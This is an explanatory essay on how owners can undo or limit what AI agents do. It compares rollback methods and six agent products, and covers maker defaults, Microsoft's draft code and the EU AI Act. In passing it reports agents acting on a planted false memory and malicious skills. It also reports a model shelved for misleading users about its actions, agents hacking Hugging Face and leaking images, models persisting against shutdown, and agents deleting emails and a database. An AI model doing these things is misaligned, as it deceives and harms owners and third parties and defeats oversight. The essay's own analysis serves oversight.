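Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are labeled irreversible. These labels are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he agreed with about half and moved most of the others to a more serious class. You also can't tell from a tool's name whether its action can be undone. For example, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

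### Ways to put things back

A snapshot is a saved copy of the agent's files at one moment. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that takes a snapshot before each step and lets the agent return to any of them with a note about what went wrong. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 long engineering assignments when it could only continue from its mistakes, and 87.8% when it could go back.

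The system restores both the agent's files and its record of the conversation. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the record but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than when they never went back. A shop owner who restores her files should also correct the agent's memory, or the next run may act on changes that no longer exist.

This is good evidence that snapshots help agents finish coding work, but weaker evidence that they would help an absent owner. The system restores only files in the agent's workspace and can't undo network requests or changes at outside services. It also relies mainly on the agent to decide when to roll back, as *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out. An owner needs a way to trigger the rollback herself, since the agent may not recognise its mistake.

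Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good work. If the agent damages the price list at 3:00 and the owner adds new prices at 9:00, restoring the 2:00 version removes both changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased later edits in all eight trials that included them. Software that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in different paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

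Soft deletion is simpler. The mail service moves deleted emails to a trash folder and keeps them for a fixed time, so an owner whose agent deletes 750 emails can move them back. This works only if the agent lacks permission to empty the trash and the owner notices the loss before the service clears it.

Delayed sending gives the agent's operator time to cancel a message before it leaves the outbox. The delay has to be longer than the operator needs to react. If stopping the agent takes the operator 150 seconds, a 30-second delay is too short, while ten minutes is probably enough during the day. At night, the operator has a real chance to cancel the message only if it is held until morning.

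To undo a change at an outside service, the agent may need to take a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking it made by mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Planarian, a system that records a compensating action for each remote change and carries out those actions during a rollback. This works only if such an action exists and succeeds. If the agent moved a customer's appointment and somebody else has since taken the old slot, moving it back will fail.

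A compensating action should also check that nobody has changed the same thing since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi reversed a database change only if the value was still the one the agent had written, so any newer update was kept.

All these methods require the owner to know what the agent did and why. If the agent has issued refunds based on the false note that a stranger planted in its memory, a log of refunds alone won't separate them from the genuine ones. If each entry also identifies the memories and messages behind the decision, she can find every refund that relied on the note. Ding and colleagues argue that without such links, nobody can work out which decisions need repair.

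There is little evidence on how well an owner can undo what an agent did while she was away. Few of the works in Ding and colleagues' survey cover rollback, and some of those only correct an agent's memory or reverse a half-finished task. Even fewer cover undoing effects in the outside world. UndoBench used simulated services with one fault per run and didn't test failures during the undo itself. None of these tests measured how much of the damage an owner could repair in her own accounts the next morning.

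### What nobody can undo

Disclosure is the clearest case of an action that can't be undone. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, deleting the message from the shop's account doesn't remove it from the stranger's. Even if the stranger deletes it, he may have already read or copied it. The same applies to a home address sent to a buyer or an insulting reply to a good customer, though an apology may help with the insult.

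Files deleted without a copy can't be recovered either, nor can the time other people spend acting on a mistake. A refund may return the $400 from a wrong payment but not the overdraft fee the payment caused. If a customer rides across town for an appointment that doesn't exist, the shop can offer her a free repair but can't give back the morning she lost.

If an agent discloses private information or destroys the only copy of something, a kill switch can only prevent more harm, and a snapshot can't reverse what has already happened. For these actions, the owner has to rely on controls that act beforehand, such as limiting the agent's access or holding the action until she wakes up.

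## Who should set the limits?

Preventive controls help only if somebody has set them. The owner, the company that makes the agent, an employer's IT administrator or a legislature can set them. At the end of 2026, the makers decide most of the limits, because an owner can choose only among the settings a product offers.

### Six products compared

The table compares six agents as of the dates shown. The entry for Muse comes from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The entry for Gemini Spark, Google's agent, comes from Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. The entry for Autopilot, Microsoft's agent for office work, comes from Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026). "Unconfirmed" means the product may or may not have the control.

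| Agent | What runs without fresh approval | Spending cap | Who can stop it | Record of its work | What an administrator can disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dots, Sept–Dec 2026 | Read-only research, and actions the owner's rules allow | Usage limits on each plan; limits for purchases planned | The owner or OpenAI | Work in progress, scheduled and completed | Cloud browser, network access and cloud computer, on Enterprise plans |
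| Meta Muse, Sept 2026 | Lower-risk tasks the owner has already authorised | Unconfirmed, but every purchase needs approval | The owner; a separate checker can block actions | Everything it has done and plans to do | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini Spark, Aug 2026 | Steps that Google doesn't class as needing confirmation | Usage limits on each plan; cap on purchases unconfirmed | The owner, but perhaps not while offline | Steps taken, and files read or changed | Unconfirmed |
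| Microsoft Autopilot, Nov 2026 | Work towards the user's goals, unless the user asks to confirm a step | Computing credits for each user; cap on purchases unconfirmed | An administrator; the user's own stop control is unconfirmed | Sign-ins and actions, under the agent's own ID | The whole agent, or its access to particular resources |
| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Work in folders the owner has opened to it | Unconfirmed | The owner | Logs that companies can check afterwards | Unconfirmed |
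| OpenClaw, Aug 2026 | Whatever the owner's settings allow, with the sandbox off by default | Built-in cap unconfirmed; the owner can cap the model account | Whoever controls the computer | Unconfirmed | Whatever the company's control of the computer allows |

Autopilot gives administrators the most control. An administrator must switch it on and set up metered billing before it runs, and each agent has a named person responsible for it. Scout, an earlier Microsoft agent built on OpenClaw, also required the organisation to opt in, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* (2026).

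Autopilot is also the only one of the six with a confirmed computing cap that someone other than its maker can set. Microsoft estimates that an agent doing light work, such as sorting email, uses 5,000 to 10,000 credits in a month of 20 working days, while one doing several jobs all day uses more than 40,000. If an administrator sets a cap of 25,000 and the agent uses 2,000 a day, it stops halfway through the thirteenth working day. Its monitoring stops too, as Mynavi News points out, so the company needs a person ready to take over. Spark's limit on simultaneous tasks can also leave work undone, because a scheduled task doesn't start if 15 are already running.

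The stop controls are weaker than they look in the table. An owner can pause a dot from its profile, but Tom's Guide warns that she may have to individually stop any separately scheduled tasks and any work the dot has handed to Codex or ChatGPT Work. In Spark, the stop button in Chrome's side panel ends only the web browsing. Gemini then tries to continue the task another way, perhaps with a remote browser or another tool. A different button cancels the whole task. Turning Spark off pauses its schedules, but turning it back on automatically resumes them, including any that caused the problem.

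### Should users choose?

Google and Meta both present their agents as being under the user's control. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* says that the agent "always operates under your direction", because users choose whether to turn it on and which apps it connects to. Meta says that each person decides how much access Muse gets.

The best argument for letting owners set the limits is that risk depends on facts only they know. Losing $400 to a fake invoice would annoy one shop but cause another to miss a rent payment. A leak from an inbox does more harm if it holds patients' test results than if it holds newsletters. No company can write a single rule that suits all of these owners. Muse's permissions let owners account for such differences because, according to Axios, they can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time.

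But owners can choose only what the product lets them choose. A dot's owner who wants to allow overnight purchases of up to $50 can't yet do so through ChatGPT Wallet. Many of the other choices are only instructions to the model, and an owner who typed in all seven rules that Tom's Guide suggests for dots might reasonably mistake them for enforced limits.

Users also have to be watching, yet Google markets an agent that works "even while you're sleeping". On its help page, Google calls active supervision the most important protection against risk and says the safeguards aren't meant to replace it. It also warns that an owner who is offline may be unable to stop a scheduled task from doing something unintended, so it advises against scheduling anything sensitive. That is good advice, but it leaves each user to work out which tasks are sensitive, and Summer Yue lost 200 emails to a task as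 apparently dull as tidying an inbox.

### Should makers set firm defaults?

Chris Riley thinks ordinary users shouldn't have to judge agents at all. He runs the Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes moving personal data safely between services. His *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (2026) cites researchers who found that 12% to 20% of the skills (add-on instructions and tools) in OpenClaw's repository and similar ones were malicious. An owner choosing a calendar skill for her agent has no practical way to tell whether it is malicious.

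Some of the most important facts about an agent are available only to its maker. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI shelved a more powerful Astra model because the model had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. An owner could not have discovered this by trying the model on her email for a week, and no custom rule would have made up for it.

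The harder a default is to change, the more it protects people. Users of Anthropic's Chrome extension can choose to always allow Claude's actions on a site, but Claude still has to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The read-only limit on a dot's proactive research is similarly firm. OpenAI's workspace agents, a separate product for businesses, have a softer default. They ask before every change, but builders can set some apps to "Never ask".

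Companies already get firmer protection than individuals. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, an Enterprise administrator has to allow tasks triggered by events, such as a new email, before any employee can create one. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* adds that an employee's own settings can't override the organisation's policies. A person with a private account has no administrator, and neither do many small firms. Under30CEO's *Copilot for Business Becomes Microsoft's New Office Front Door* says that often nobody in a ten-person start-up is responsible for the decision, and recommends naming one person to manage permissions and spending. The bicycle shop's owner would be naming herself, so the only limits set by anyone else would be the maker's defaults.

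Makers have a conflict of interest in setting the limits because they also want people to use their agents. Meta's executives told Axios that asking about every small action leads people to approve reflexively. The evidence supports them, but asking less often also makes the product more convenient, so outsiders can't easily tell whether such a decision was made for safety or commercial reasons. Makers also don't always know what their agents are doing. Two months after its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was still trying to establish the full scope of their activity, and had recently said that the agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

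Riley proposes that independent institutions test agents and publish lists of the ones people can trust. This does address the conflict of interest, though Riley has a stake in the idea because his organisation runs a similar registry for data transfers. A registry would help less with OpenClaw. OpenClaw's code is open, so users can remove any default the maintainers choose, and approval of the original would not cover a modified copy.

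### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's insider argument

Microsoft has published rules for how its models should behave and for how companies should contain them. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), puts human control ahead of finishing the job. A model has to accept being shut down, and it has to fail a task if it can't complete it within the rules.

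That would address the persistence Anthropic found in its own models. But companies would still need a kill switch, because Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also applies only to Microsoft's own models, so it wouldn't cover another company's model running inside a Microsoft product.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues for outside controls. In The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026), he compares an advanced model to a powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control, and says an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. At Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, he admitted that nobody can fully explain how large models reach their answers. According to Under30CEO, his remedy is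 to limit what agents may do.

A company can require a second signature on large payments without deciding whether its bookkeeper is honest. It can apply the same rule to an agent without settling what goals, if any, the model has. But a bookkeeper who steals can lose her job or go to prison, which stops many people who have the opportunity. Nothing comparable restrains an agent, which can also act far faster, so its limits should probably be tighter than those for an employee with the same duties.

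Nadella's company also sells the controls he recommends. According to El Destape's *Chau a las tareas repetitivas* (2026), he said at Ignite that Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents' identity and security, already covered more than 50 million agents. His argument doesn't depend on buying Microsoft's version, but it assumes an authorised person other than the user, which fits a company with an IT department much better than a household.

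### Should the law protect everyone else?

Owners and makers at least agree to the arrangement between them. The Philadelphia detectives who might have followed a false tip never agreed to it, and neither did the shop's customers, whose phone numbers are in an inbox that an agent reads. Every control in the table belongs to the owner, the maker or an administrator, so a customer can't look at the log, lower the cap or stop the agent. This lack of consent and control is the main argument for minimum legal duties, and giving owners better settings wouldn't fix it.

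Some outsiders can protect themselves from agents because they control a website. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reports, and several airlines and retailers refuse to deal with shopping agents. A person whose home address an agent has passed to a stranger has no similar way to protect themselves.

Legal duties could also keep useful products from people. Google doesn't offer Spark in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland or Nigeria, but its help page gives no reason and OpenAI has launched dots in the EU and Britain, so it would be a mistake to assume regulation is the cause. A duty that costs every maker the same amount will burden small makers most, and it is unclear who would have to comply for an open-source project like OpenClaw.

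### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

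That last phrase requires more than switching the agent off. An agent stopped after cancelling one appointment but before booking the next has halted, but hardly in a safe state. A pause that leaves delegated work running would probably fall short too. Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting, but not constant monitoring. That leaves open how much an agent in a high-risk job could do overnight.

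The organisation that uses a high-risk system, called the deployer, has duties of its own under Article 26. It must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and monitor the system. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the maker. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Both articles were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 is not yet in force.

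When it does, most personal assistants will fall outside it. The Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, and the listed purposes include recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring, policing and border control. Reading email, booking travel and buying a coffee maker aren't on the list, however much access the agent has. The Act also exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities.

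The bicycle shop shows where the line falls:

- **The owner's holiday.** If her agent books flights for her family, she has no duties as a deployer.
- **Customer complaints.** This is business use, so the exemption for personal activities doesn't apply. But answering complaints isn't a high-risk purpose, so Articles 14 and 26 still don't cover it.
- **Hiring a mechanic.** If the agent filters job applications, the use is probably high-risk. If its maker never intended it for recruitment, the owner could even take on the maker's legal duties under Article 25, because she is the one who gave it that purpose.

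The agent has the same power in all three cases. Only the hiring work triggers the oversight rules, even though a mistake there might affect four applicants and a mistake in the complaints folder could expose every customer's address. That makes sense for a law concerned with unfair decisions about people, but it is poorly suited to agents that do harm by deleting, sending or paying.

Riley makes a related criticism of Article 73, which requires makers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. He cites other writers who see agents as a large gap in the Act and find shortcomings in how the Act handles performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. If an ordinary assistant sent a false tip to a European police force, Article 73 would probably not require its maker to report it.

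Article 50 of the Act does apply to personal assistants. Since August 2, 2026, it has required makers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A customer exchanging messages with an agent at 2 a.m. should therefore be able to tell that it is an AI. The requirement is less clear when the agent drafts a reply and the owner sends it at 8:20.

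### NIST and the cybersecurity agencies

American and allied agencies have so far offered non-binding standards work and advice. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked the public for evidence on how to secure agents against threats such as hijacking. In February, it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how an organisation can identify an agent, decide what it may do and trace its actions to a responsible person.

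Shops won't build a different check for each maker's agents, so common standards would help even people who never read them. Microsoft is working with 40 organisations on transparency standards that fit NIST's initiative, according to El Destape. But identity is a limited safeguard, because it can show that a request came from a particular owner's agent without showing that the owner wanted it.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and plan for it to behave unexpectedly. They also recommend giving each agent a verified identity and credentials that expire quickly. They say a person should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which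 actions those are.

The advice fits the cases of Yue's inbox and Replit's database well, but the agencies wrote it for organisations with security staff. Someone who installs an agent on her phone is not in that audience, and only the agent's maker could carry out most of the recommendations for her.

### Who should set which limit?

These positions conflict less if the maker decides which controls exist and the owner sets their levels. Only the owner knows whether her overnight cap should be $20 or $200, but she has no reason to want a product without a working cap. The maker can therefore build one in and require her to choose the amount before the first unattended run. The maker can also hold every payment for approval by default and let the owner exempt a narrow class of payments, up to a set amount and until a set date.

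A stop button is different because there is no level to choose. A button that leaves subagents or scheduled jobs running helps neither the owner nor a stranger who is receiving the agent's emails. A button that stops everything is a good candidate for a legal minimum, along with a record that the agent can't edit and a way for outsiders to report harm. The EU's list of purposes runs into difficulty because regulators have to predict what people will use agents for, and none of these three measures requires that.

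The owner should have the most freedom where she alone bears the loss, such as when she lets an agent reorganise her own files, and less where the loss falls on others. For example, the agent's maker has good grounds to refuse her a setting that lets the agent email customers' details without review, because she can't consent on the customers' behalf.

For now, no law requires any of this for an ordinary personal assistant. An owner who wants a limit she can't loosen on her own has to pick a product that has one, or give somebody else the administrator's password. The shop's bookkeeper, who already approves payments up to $500, would be a sensible choice.
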